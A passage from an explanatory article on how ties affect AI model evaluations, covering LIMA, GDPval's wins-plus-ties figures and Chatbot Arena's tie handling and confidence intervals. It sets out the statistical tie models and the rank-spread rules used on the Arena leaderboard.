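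The result against Alpaca 65B is the strongest evidence for the paper's main argument. Zhou and colleagues made this model by fine-tuning LLaMa 65B, the base model they also used for LIMA, on 52,000 examples written by an earlier OpenAI model. LIMA won more than half the verdicts outright, so it wins under every rule for counting ties. DaVinci003 and GPT-4 differed from LIMA in their pretraining as well as their alignment, so even a clear result against either would be weaker evidence of how many fine-tuning examples a model needs.

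The test prompts may have helped LIMA, though. One group of researchers wrote 200 of the training examples, and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Zhou and colleagues disclose that the groups had significant contact beforehand and came to share some assumptions. The researchers also chose crowd workers who agreed most with one another in a screening task, which probably made the verdicts more uniform than those of a random group of users.

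Later work weakened the case for careful selection. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* trained a smaller Llama model on the 1,000 longest answers in the Alpaca dataset and compared it with the same model trained on LIMA's examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the long answers won 46.3 per cent of comparisons, tied 25.4 per cent and lost 28.3 per cent. Its win rate is below half, but rises to 59 per cent if each tie counts as half a win.

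The number of ties depends on the question raters are asked as well as on the models. Across LIMA's five comparisons, ties made up 21 to 25 per cent of human verdicts and 15 to 26 per cent of GPT-4's. *LIMIT* used the same 300 prompts with different models, and had GPT-4 rank the two answers through the AlpacaEval software. Only 1 to 5 prompts per comparison ended in a tie. With so few ties, counting them as half-wins instead of excluding them would change a win rate by less than one point. An evaluator who reports wins plus ties can therefore raise a model's score substantially by giving raters an easy way to call a tie.

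### How GDPval compares models with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. The tasks call for products such as spreadsheets, legal documents and slide decks, and take a professional about seven hours on average. The published results use a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

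For each GDPval task, a grader from the relevant occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour to grade on average. The grading isn't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. These verdicts are clustered by task. If all 1,980 were independent, a win rate near 50 per cent without ties would have a margin of error of 2.2 points. If the nine verdicts on each task always agreed, the effective sample size would be 220, the number of tasks, and the margin would be 6.6 points. The true margin is between the two, so GDPval can't separate models that are a point or two apart.

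Like Zhou and colleagues, Patwardhan and colleagues give a tie half credit when they measure agreement between graders and full credit in their headline figure. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in their 2025 paper, as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6 per cent of cases. The professional won the other 52.4 per cent outright, so Claude Opus 4.1 was behind however ties are counted.

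People can easily leave out the word "ties" when they repeat such figures. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* presents the 47.6 per cent as how often the AI did better than an expert. Patwardhan and colleagues may have made a similar mistake. In their calculation of time savings, they define GPT-5's win rate as how often graders rated its work better, and put it at 39.0 per cent. However, OpenAI later reported 35.5 per cent clear wins for GPT-5 and 38.8 per cent wins or ties.

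### GPT-5.2 and the 50 per cent line

Those later figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which lists wins or ties, clear wins, and "no ties" for each model. The tie, loss and other rates below follow from the first two measures.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
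| Wins plus ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Half-win rule | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| Decisive verdicts only | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| OpenAI's "no ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 Pro is above 50 per cent on both wins plus ties and clear wins, and GPT-5 is below 50 per cent on both. GPT-5.2 Thinking is above 50 per cent on wins plus ties but 0.2 points below it on clear wins, which is far too small a gap to distinguish from 50 per cent with this many tasks.

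With 21.1 per cent ties, a model exactly level with the professionals would score 39.5 per cent on wins alone and 60.5 per cent on wins plus ties, so 50 per cent is the wrong threshold for either measure. GPT-5.2 Thinking is well above both parity scores. With ties counted as half a win, which puts parity at 50 per cent, its interval runs from about 55 to 66 per cent even if the nine verdicts on each task are treated as one, assuming that OpenAI used the same 220 tasks. The results therefore support OpenAI's statement that the model outperforms professionals on these tasks, although 70.9 per cent exaggerates the lead.

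More than half of the headline improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking came from ties. Wins plus ties rose by 32.1 points, with 14.3 from clear wins and 17.8 from ties. The newer model may have matched professionals more often, or graders may have become more willing to call a tie. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking also depends on the measure, at 3 points on wins plus ties and 10 on clear wins.

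OpenAI doesn't define "no ties" either. The published figures for the GPT-5.2 models are more than 2 points below the win rates among decisive verdicts, even though excluding ties is the obvious reading of the term. They are much closer to the rates that count each tie as half a win, which would fit an evaluation in which graders had to choose a side and split their former ties almost evenly.

### Results from 2026

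Scores on wins plus ties kept rising in 2026. A conference poster for *GDPval* describes several models as above the "50% parity line", with the best at about 74 per cent. In March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 82.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

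The GPT-5.5 announcement reports only the combined share of wins and ties, so readers can't tell which of these models also won more than half their comparisons. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1 per cent of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70 per cent were ties. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less certain. If it tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking, it would have won about 46 per cent of its comparisons with the professionals and lost 33 per cent, which is more wins than losses but less than half the comparisons.

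Reporting only the combined rate of wins and ties could even hide a change in ranking. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 2.6 points on wins plus ties. If each model tied as often as its GPT-5.2 counterpart, Pro would lead by 68 per cent to 64 on wins alone, and by 75.3 to 74.4 when counting each tie as half a win.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard has both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties figure. Epoch AI charts the win rate by default. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, do not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses GDPval tasks to give models Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600. Those ratings compare models with one another and can't be converted into a win rate against professionals.

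### When a tie is a success

Wins plus ties is the right measure for an employer who wants to know whether a model's work can replace a professional's, because work that an expert grader considers as good as the professional's is good enough.

Counting ties as successes changes the time savings that Patwardhan and colleagues estimate. In one of their scenarios, a professional takes an average of 109 minutes to review the model's work and, if it falls short, another 404 minutes to do the whole task again. With GPT-5.2 Thinking's results, the average is about 312 minutes per task if the professional redoes everything except clear wins, and about 227 minutes if ties are also accepted. Neither figure includes the model's running time.

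Even wins plus ties may be too strict a test of whether work is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's. About 29 per cent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", about half were "acceptable but subpar", and in the other 23 per cent the new grader preferred the model's work. If those ratings are typical, roughly 18 per cent of all GPT-5's work was unfit for use, although it lost 61 per cent of its comparisons. About 3 per cent of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and one of those could outweigh the savings from many successes. Employers who want to know whether work is usable would learn more from rating each piece directly than from any comparison.

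A model's share of wins plus ties can't by itself show that it is better than its opponent. Two models that tie on every prompt each score 100 per cent, and any two models' scores against each other add up to 100 plus the percentage of ties. Vague tasks and hurried graders can raise both scores without any improvement in either model.

To claim that a model is at least as good as its opponent, an evaluator can use the non-inferiority test from medical trials. The evaluator chooses in advance the largest deficit that would be unimportant, then checks that the whole interval lies above the corresponding half-win rate. If that rate is 45 per cent, LIMA passes against DaVinci003, with a lower limit of 49.5 per cent. It fails against Bard, with a lower limit of 40.6 per cent, even though it was "equivalent or preferred" in 58 per cent of cases.

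## Chatbot Arena's ties: equal models or easy questions

LIMA and GDPval count a tie as a full success in their headline figures. Chatbot Arena counts it as half a win for each model, and it has far more ties. In the site's early data, more than a third of votes had no winner. How those votes are treated can change the gap between two models by about half, although it rarely changes which one ranks higher. Researchers also disagree about whether a tie is evidence that two models are equally good or only that the question was too easy to separate them.

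### Four buttons and two kinds of tie

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote before they learn which models wrote the two answers, and they can continue the conversation before voting. They can choose either answer as the winner, "tie" or "both bad". The last two options both leave the pair without a winner, but visitors will choose "tie" when both answers are excellent and "both bad" when both are useless.

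That fourth button explains much of the disagreement about how common ties are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 17.0 per cent were "both bad". The tie rate is 18.7 per cent if only ordinary ties count, 35.7 per cent if "both bad" votes count as ties too, and 22.5 per cent if "both bad" votes are removed from the data.

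Published tie rates vary in this way. In their work on ranking chatbots, Ameli and colleagues give a rate of 20.4 per cent for 1,374,996 votes on 129 models, but in the slides for their conference talk they put ties at over a third of Arena's data. The lower figure is close to the share of ordinary ties, and the higher one is close to the share of ordinary ties and "both bad" votes combined. Draws make up 30 to 40 per cent of votes in the three datasets that Tang and colleagues use, which suggests that they count "both bad" votes too.

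The rest of the variation comes from the models, the prompts and the date. Two of Tang and colleagues' datasets come from special versions of the site, one for models that search the web and one for questions about images. In Ameli and colleagues' slides, a chart of tie rates for each pair of 25 leading models has a scale from 15 to 40 per cent. In Chen and colleagues' log, the monthly share of "both bad" votes ranged from 13.8 to 20.6 per cent.

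### A tie as one win and one loss

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so Arena's original fitting code converts each tie into two results, one win for each model. It counts every decisive vote twice so that all votes have the same weight. This is equivalent to the half-win rule, which counts a tie as half a win for each model, with all the numbers doubled. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a blog post that works through the code, shows that the code treats "both bad" votes the same as ordinary ties.

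Suppose A wins 50 of 100 votes against B, ties 30 and loses 20. The code counts 2 × 50 + 30 = 130 wins for A and 2 × 20 + 30 = 70 for B. The odds are 130/70, or 1.86, and the Elo gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.86), about 108 points. Dropping the ties raises the odds to 50/20, or 2.5, and the gap to 159 points.

Both gaps are correct, but they measure different things. A gap of 108 points corresponds to an expected score of 65 per cent, which is A's average when a tie earns half a point. A gap of 159 points corresponds to 71 per cent, which is A's share of the decisive votes. A wins only half of all votes, so the 108-point gap should not be read as a 65 per cent win rate.

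The gap between two models' ratings shrinks as ties become more common. If A always wins five of every seven decisive votes, its lead over B is 159 points with no ties, 124 with 20 per cent ties and 91 with 40 per cent. If every pair of models tied equally often, the whole scale would be compressed but the order would change little. But a tie pulls two ratings together, so tying unusually often lowers a leading model's rating and raises a weak model's.

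Arena has since replaced the code. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post from the company that now runs the site, presents the software behind the current leaderboards. The software fits a Bradley-Terry model with optional adjustments for features such as style. This model still has no tie outcome, so tied votes have to be split or dropped before the fit. The software also reweights votes. According to Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site shows new and leading models more often than others, and the weights stop this from biasing the scores. The weights do not correct for how often models tie.

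### Models with room for a tie

Rao and Kupper published the best-known extension of the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. It assumes that a rater perceives some difference in quality between two answers. That difference is the true gap between the models, ln a − ln b for strengths a and b, plus random variation with a logistic distribution. If the rater picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero, the result is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

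Rao and Kupper added a threshold, η. The rater picks A only if the difference is above η, picks B only if it is below −η, and otherwise calls a tie. Requiring A to clear a threshold has the same effect as multiplying B's strength by θ = e^η, so the probabilities are

P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / ((a + θb)(b + θa))

The third line is 1 minus the sum of the first two. When θ = 1, there is no threshold, so the tie probability is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

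Davidson's model takes a more direct route and treats a tie as a third competitor of sorts, with its own weight. A win for A has weight a, a win for B has weight b, and a tie has weight ν√(ab), which is the geometric mean of the two strengths multiplied by a tie parameter, ν. Dividing each weight by the total gives

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The geometric mean is largest relative to a + b when the strengths are equal. Ties therefore become rarer as the strengths grow more unequal, as in the Rao-Kupper model.

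A single observed tie rate is enough to set the parameter in either the Davidson or the Rao-Kupper model. For equal strengths, the Davidson tie probability is ν/(2 + ν) and the Rao-Kupper one is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). Setting each equal to Ameli and colleagues' average tie rate of 20.4 per cent gives ν = 0.51 and θ = 1.51. This is a simplification, because it treats the average as if it came from evenly matched language models. A θ of 1.51 corresponds to a threshold of about 72 Elo points, so a rater who perceives a smaller difference calls a tie. The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models then make different predictions for unequal opponents.

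| Odds from the strengths | Elo gap | Tie rate, Davidson | Tie rate, Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 120 | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| 4 to 1 | 241 | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| 10 to 1 | 400 | 12.8% | 6.9% |

Part of the difference arises because the two statistical models define strength differently. In Davidson's, strength odds of 4 to 1 mean that A wins four decisive votes for each of B's. In Rao and Kupper's, the same strengths give A about 5.1 decisive votes for each of B's, because the threshold reduces the weaker language model's win rate by a larger proportion. When the decisive odds are 4 to 1 in both, the Rao-Kupper tie rate rises from 13 to 15 per cent, still below Davidson's 17.

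The choice of tie model affects the size of the gaps on a leaderboard. If one language model has 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses against another, the Rao-Kupper model fits the votes exactly with θ = 2 and strength odds of 2 to 1, a gap of 120 Elo points. The Davidson model gives odds of 2.5 to 1, or 159 points, the same as dropping the ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 108 points. All three are valid results from the same 100 votes, and they differ only because they treat ties differently.

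The order of the models is much harder to change. In Davidson's formula, a tie contributes √a × √b to the likelihood, so it counts as half a win for each model. When every pair of models has the same number of votes, the Davidson model with one shared tie parameter therefore ranks the models in exactly the order of their points under the half-win rule. Arena's pairs have unequal numbers of votes, so the match there is not exact, but both methods use the same point totals.

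### A tie threshold for every pair

Ameli and colleagues tested how well these models describe real votes. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts no ties. With a single tie parameter for all 129 language models, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models did better, but their errors in predicting ties were still above 10 per cent. Some pairs tied much more or less often than the gap in their strengths would suggest. For instance, two versions of the same language model may give nearly identical answers to many prompts and so tie more often than equally strong models from different developers.

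One remedy would be to estimate a separate threshold for each pair, but 129 models form 8,256 pairs, many of which have few votes. Ameli and colleagues instead built the thresholds from a smaller set of numbers, called factors, assigned to individual models. In the simplest case, each model has one factor, its tendency to tie, and a pair's threshold is the sum of its two models' factors. Adding factors allows for more complicated patterns, in which a model ties often with some opponents and seldom with others. With ten factors per model, there are 1,290 numbers to estimate instead of 8,256.

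Those extra numbers can fit noise as well as real patterns. When Ameli and colleagues tested the predictions on votes they had held back from the fit, ten factors greatly reduced the error on ties, but the improvement disappeared with twenty. This overfitting limits how much detail even a million votes can provide about which models tie with each other.

Better predictions of ties hardly changed the ranking. Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of their statistical models, with and without tie parameters, and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ. This statistic is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.96 to 1. At 0.96, two rankings disagree about 2 per cent of pairs, or about 165 of the 8,256. The disagreements were mostly near the bottom of the table, and the top ranks changed little. Letting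 each language model's performance vary, with the variation correlated between models, had more effect than the treatment of ties. The rankings that included this variation formed a separate group from those that left it out.

Chen and colleagues found much the same with a simpler method. They calculated a Bradley-Terry rating for each model in their log, then recalculated the ratings without ties as a check. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.999.

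Even with a correlation that high, the top of a leaderboard can change. If ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points across all the models, a correlation of 0.999 is compatible with typical discrepancies of about 4.5 points for an individual model. That is much smaller than the gap between a 2023 chatbot and a 2024 one, but it could be enough to swap two leading models that are 3 points apart. Evidence that tie handling preserves the overall ranking is therefore weaker evidence that it preserves which model is first.

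### Better predictions without the draws

Tang and colleagues question whether a rating system should respond to ties. When two models tie, an Elo update lowers the higher rating and raises the lower one, treating the tie as evidence that the models are closer in ability than their ratings indicate. But if a visitor asks for the capital of France, both models will answer correctly, and the tie provides almost no information about either.

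They tested this on 106,000 votes between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 between 17 models that can interpret images. They used four rating systems: Elo; Glicko-2, a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is; an online version of Bradley-Terry, which updates after every vote; and TrueSkill, which Microsoft designed to match players on Xbox Live. Each system went through the votes in chronological order, predicting a win, a loss or a draw from the current ratings and then updating them. They ran each system once with all updates and once without updates after draws, but had it predict the draws in both runs.

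Skipping the draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and dataset. The average relative gain was 3.0 per cent for Elo, 1.1 for Bradley-Terry, 0.7 for Glicko-2 and 0.5 for TrueSkill. These gains were small, and the predictions were not very good. On the web-search data, for example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3 to 47.3 per cent. Always predicting a draw would have been right for 30 to 40 per cent of votes.

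Tang and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the improvement from ignoring draws. It does not come just from using less data, because skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. It also does not depend on how close two ratings must be before the system predicts a draw, because ignoring draws gave better results at every margin they tested.

The random control cannot rule out another explanation. Elo and the online Bradley-Terry system change ratings by a fixed step, so each update slightly reduces the influence of earlier votes. A draw reduces it as much as a win does but provides little evidence about which model is better. If 35 per cent of votes are draws, the last 100 updates contain about 65 decisive votes when the system includes draws and 100 when it skips them. Skipping updates at random leaves the figure at about 65. Ratings that ignore draws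 would then be more accurate because they reflect more decisive votes, even if every draw were between two equal models.

The results fit this explanation. Elo gained most from skipping draws, while Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, the two systems that adjust the size of their rating updates to their uncertainty, gained least. Tang and colleagues suggest that Elo may have gained most because it does not model uncertainty. Arena's leaderboard fits all the votes at once and does not discount old ones, so its gains may be even smaller. A more direct test would refit the ratings to all earlier votes before each prediction, once with ties and once without.

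### What predicts a draw

As a second piece of evidence, Tang and colleagues found that models with similar ratings were no more likely to draw than models further apart. They grouped the 106,000 text votes by the gap between the two models' ratings and calculated a risk ratio for each group, which is the probability of a draw in that group divided by the probability in all the other votes. The ratios were close to 1 except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where they were between 0.89 and 0.96.

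But a statistical model in which ties depend on closeness predicts nearly the same pattern. Suppose evenly matched language models tie 35 per cent of the time, which is typical of these datasets. Davidson's formula then gives a tie rate of 34 per cent at a gap of 100 Elo points and 31.5 per cent at 200, which is 0.90 times the rate for equal models. If the widest gaps in the data were around 200 points, the observed ratios are about what Davidson's model would produce. The Rao-Kupper model implies a steeper fall and fits less well. So the flat pattern is evidence against a strict threshold, but it can't show that ties are unrelated to closeness.

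To test whether draws depended on the question, Tang and colleagues took 3,000 of the text votes and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate each question from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as average on questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. They were somewhat less likely on highly subjective questions. No other rating had a draw rate significantly different from the average.

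This supports the claim that easy and factual questions produce more draws, but such questions explain only a small part of the total. If the usual draw rate is 35 per cent, a ratio of 1.37 raises it to 48 per cent, so about half of voters would still pick a winner on the easiest questions. If GPT-4.1 gave one question in five a difficulty of 0, the extra draws on those questions would add less than 3 percentage points to the overall draw rate. The effects of difficulty and subjectivity can't be added together, because a question such as "What is the capital of France?" is both very easy and very objective.

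Tang and colleagues report no check of GPT-4.1's ratings against human ones. Random mistakes in the ratings would usually hide part of a real effect, making 1.37 too low. A systematic mistake could make it too high. For instance, if GPT-4.1 tends to call a question easy when language models all answer it the same way, the rating partly measures how similar the answers are. Similar answers lead to draws whether or not the question is easy for a person.

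Counting "both bad" votes as draws probably also obscures the effect of difficulty. Very easy questions should produce more ordinary ties, and very hard ones more pairs of bad answers. When the two are combined, either the draw rate would be higher at both ends of the difficulty range and flat in the middle, or the two effects would partly cancel out. Tang and colleagues found an increase only at the easy end. Analyzing the two kinds of vote separately could show whether difficulty has a larger effect on each than on the combined rate.

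Ameli and colleagues model ties in more detail, while Tang and colleagues would ignore them. Yet both found that the gap between two models' ratings is a poor guide to how often the models tie. Ameli and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the pair of models, and Tang and colleagues attribute it to the question. Both explanations could be right, since a tie depends on the two models' answers to a specific prompt.

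### "Both bad" as a verdict on quality

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the tie rate depend on the question. They replaced the output layer of a small language model so that, given a prompt, the model produces a strength for each of 130 chatbots, then trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The trained model uses only the prompt, not the chatbots' answers. One version also produces a Rao-Kupper tie parameter for each prompt, so it can predict frequent ties on simple arithmetic and few on poems.

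Frick and colleagues compared their prompt-specific models with a single average leaderboard on 41,507 votes held out from training. The average leaderboard predicted votes better than a constant guess, and the best prompt-specific model improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. This supports Tang and colleagues' view that rating systems should account for the question, though it concerns votes in general more than ties.

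"Both bad" votes needed something new, because they carry information about quality that the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the ratios between strengths, can't represent. Frick and colleagues fixed the scale by adding an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1. For strengths a and b and a tie parameter λ of at least 1, their "grounded" model is

P(A wins) = a / (a + λb + 1)

P(B wins) = b / (b + λa + 1)

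P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + a + b)

and an ordinary tie has the remaining probability. At λ = 1 the first three add up to 1 and ordinary ties vanish. The stronger the two models are, the less often voters should reject both.

For two equal models with Arena's average rates of 18.7 per cent ties and 17.0 per cent "both bad" votes, the grounded model gives each a strength of 2.44, with a λ of 1.70. If both strengths double, "both bad" votes fall from 17 to 9 per cent and ordinary ties rise from 19 to 22 per cent. A Bradley-Terry fit would not register this change, because the models are still equal. The half-win rule treats both kinds of vote the same, although an ordinary tie suggests that the models are good enough and a "both bad" vote suggests that neither is.

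Frick and colleagues used the grounded version in a router, a system that sends each prompt to the chatbot expected to answer it best. On Arena in January 2025, their best router scored 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the top individual model available to it. This shows that prompt-specific strengths are useful, but not how much the "both bad" votes added.

### Voters who become harder to please

A fixed point on the scale is useful only if voters' standard for "bad" stays the same, and Chen and colleagues found that it doesn't. They studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanging models, which either had published weights or were dated versions that the developer had promised not to alter. Within the same pair, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of ordinary ties stayed flat, so almost all of the increase came from votes that would otherwise have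 picked a winner.

Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both bad" votes rose in every pair, from an average of 15.5 per cent to 23.3 per cent.

Harder prompts could also explain the rise. Chen and colleagues could not read the prompts, but the log includes each prompt's language and labels for features such as complexity and technical content. After they adjusted for these, the rise was 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts without follow-up questions, it was 1.30. They also compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair more than a month apart and found a rise of 2.30 points a month, although that comparison used fewer than 12,000 votes. They identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people who share a connection.

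Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as they got used to better models. "Both bad" made up 19.4 per cent of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024, even though a typical model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from the start.

In the grounded model, unchanged models get lower scores as voters' standards rise. For two equal models, an increase in "both bad" votes from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent lowers the fitted strength from 2.73 to 1.65, a loss of 88 Elo points. To correct for this, the strength of the imaginary bad model would have to increase as voters' standards rise.

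Rising standards also affect the half-win rule when "both bad" votes count as ties. In 2024, the stronger model of a pair won about 66.5 per cent of decisive votes, with no trend over the year. Suppose that decisive votes fall from 70 to 56 per cent of the total, roughly the change that Chen and colleagues measured for a fixed pair between January and August. Under the half-win rule, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 82 Elo points to 65. If ties and "both bad" votes are excluded, the lead stays at 119. A leaderboard that uses the half-win rule might therefore give the impression that the weaker model is catching up.

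The drift can be corrected because it is similar for most models. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction requires unchanged models that stay on the site long enough to serve as a reference, but Arena's policy allows it to retire a model once a newer one in the same series appears.

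## Chatbot Arena's ranks: intervals, two deciding votes and the best of many entries

The treatment of ties rarely changes the order of models on Chatbot Arena, but much smaller things can, because the leading models' scores are so close. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model had a 58 per cent win rate against the twentieth, which is a gap of 56 Elo points over 19 places, or about 3 points a place. Even against evenly matched opponents of known strength, a model would need about 13,000 votes before the standard error of its score fell to 3 points.

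### From shuffled matches to a formula

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 with online Elo updates, which made the ratings depend on the order of the votes. To deal with this, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and calculated ratings for each, as it explains in its December 2023 post *Chatbot Arena*. The results were stable enough to publish, but LMSYS also mistakenly used the spread of those 1,000 ratings as a confidence interval.

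Every shuffle contains the same votes, so the spread shows how much a rating depends on their order. At K = 32, the gap between the online ratings of two evenly matched models fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 75 points, whether the models have been compared 1,000 or 100,000 times. The sampling error in a Bradley-Terry gap falls from about 11 points after 1,000 decisive votes to about 1 point after 100,000. LMSYS concluded that its intervals had been too wide.

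The same post announced the move to Bradley-Terry, when the site had about 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) gives the theoretical reason for preferring it. If a model has a fixed true strength, a fit to all the votes converges to it, but the online score does not. Because Bradley-Terry assumes fixed strength, LMSYS also began rating versions of the same product separately. It had been pooling votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, whose separate ratings were 1,201 and 1,152.

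LMSYS calculated the new intervals with the bootstrap, refitting the ratings to resampled votes. Models with few votes now had wider intervals, as they should. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the bootstrap with a direct formula in simulations and chose the formula because its intervals were narrower in large samples. The site's public code used the bootstrap until LMArena replaced that code with the Arena-Rank package, which calculates intervals directly. This and other changes made the calculation more than 30 times faster.

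### The sandwich variance

Chiang and colleagues chose the "sandwich", or robust, variance formula. It gives valid standard errors in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model does not describe the votes exactly.

The case of two models shows how it works. Let S be the result of a vote (1, ½ or 0) and p the fitted probability that the first model wins. The textbook formula assumes that S varies around p as much as a coin toss with probability p would, which gives a variance of p(1 − p). The sandwich formula uses the variation actually observed in the votes. For the logarithm of the odds, the two standard errors are

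textbook: 1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

sandwich: √(average of (S − p)² / n) / (p(1 − p))

Multiplying either standard error by 173.7 converts it to Elo points. In the earlier example of a model with 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses, p is 0.65. The textbook standard error is 36 points, and the sandwich standard error is 30 because half-wins vary less than wins and losses. Counting every vote twice, as Arena's old code did, and then using the textbook formula would give 26 points, which is too small. With the sandwich formula, the model's lead of 108 points has an interval from 49 to 166.

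With many models, the same calculation uses matrices:

V = H⁻¹ B H⁻¹

H measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, and B measures how much individual votes vary around their fitted probabilities. The name "sandwich" refers to B sitting between two copies of H⁻¹.

The sandwich variance protects against a wrong model of the win rates, but this version still treats every vote as independent. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which means that many people had voted more than once. If those people have steady tastes, the intervals are too narrow. In simulations by Chiang and colleagues, the intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should, but the simulated votes were independent and followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

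### Why some votes count for more

When the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation, the best-fitting strengths depend on which pairs are compared most often. In the earlier example of a three-model cycle, an evaluator could put A first by collecting 1,000 votes on A against B and 100 on each of the other pairs.

Chiang and colleagues prevent this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair. In the example, each vote on A against B counts for a tenth as much as a vote on either of the other pairs. The three pairs then have equal influence, and the fit returns a three-way tie.

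However, reweighting reduces precision. If the three models do follow Bradley-Terry and are closely matched, it makes the standard error of the gap between A and B about two-thirds larger, because it discounts most of the direct evidence about that pair.

Reweighting can keep scores unbiased, as Arena's April 2026 policy claims, only for pairs of models that have some chance of being compared. A model that left the site in 2024 will never face one that arrived in 2026, so there are no votes between them to reweight. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 205 of the 243 public models they studied had almost stopped appearing in votes, without an announcement. Comparisons between those models and newer ones depend entirely on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

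Arena can also narrow its intervals by changing which votes it counts. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10 per cent of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026, and added those votes to the leaderboards in May. The new votes came from longer and harder prompts. They also favoured the model on the left, and models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms to the fit to correct for both biases. None of the new votes are ties, so they would tend to widen the gaps between models. The narrower intervals therefore describe a slightly different quantity from the earlier ones.

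### Rank spreads

Arena used to give the same rank to models that it could not separate. According to an Arena post, it now gives each model a unique "raw rank", which is its position by score, and a "rank spread", which is the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow.

- Best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

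The table applies these rules to four invented models. The last column uses another method, described in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026). It tests each model against every other, corrects for the number of tests, and counts how many are significantly better or worse. The calculation here assumes that the errors in the four scores are independent.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Arena's rank spread | Ranks from pairwise tests |
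|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,494–1,506 | 1 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,496 | 1,488–1,504 | 2 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,490 | 1,485–1,495 | 3 | 1–4 | 2–3 |
| D | 1,480 | 1,474–1,486 | 4 | 3–4 | 4 |

Model C's best rank is 1 because no other model has a lower limit above 1,495. Its worst rank is 4 because all three other models have upper limits above 1,485.

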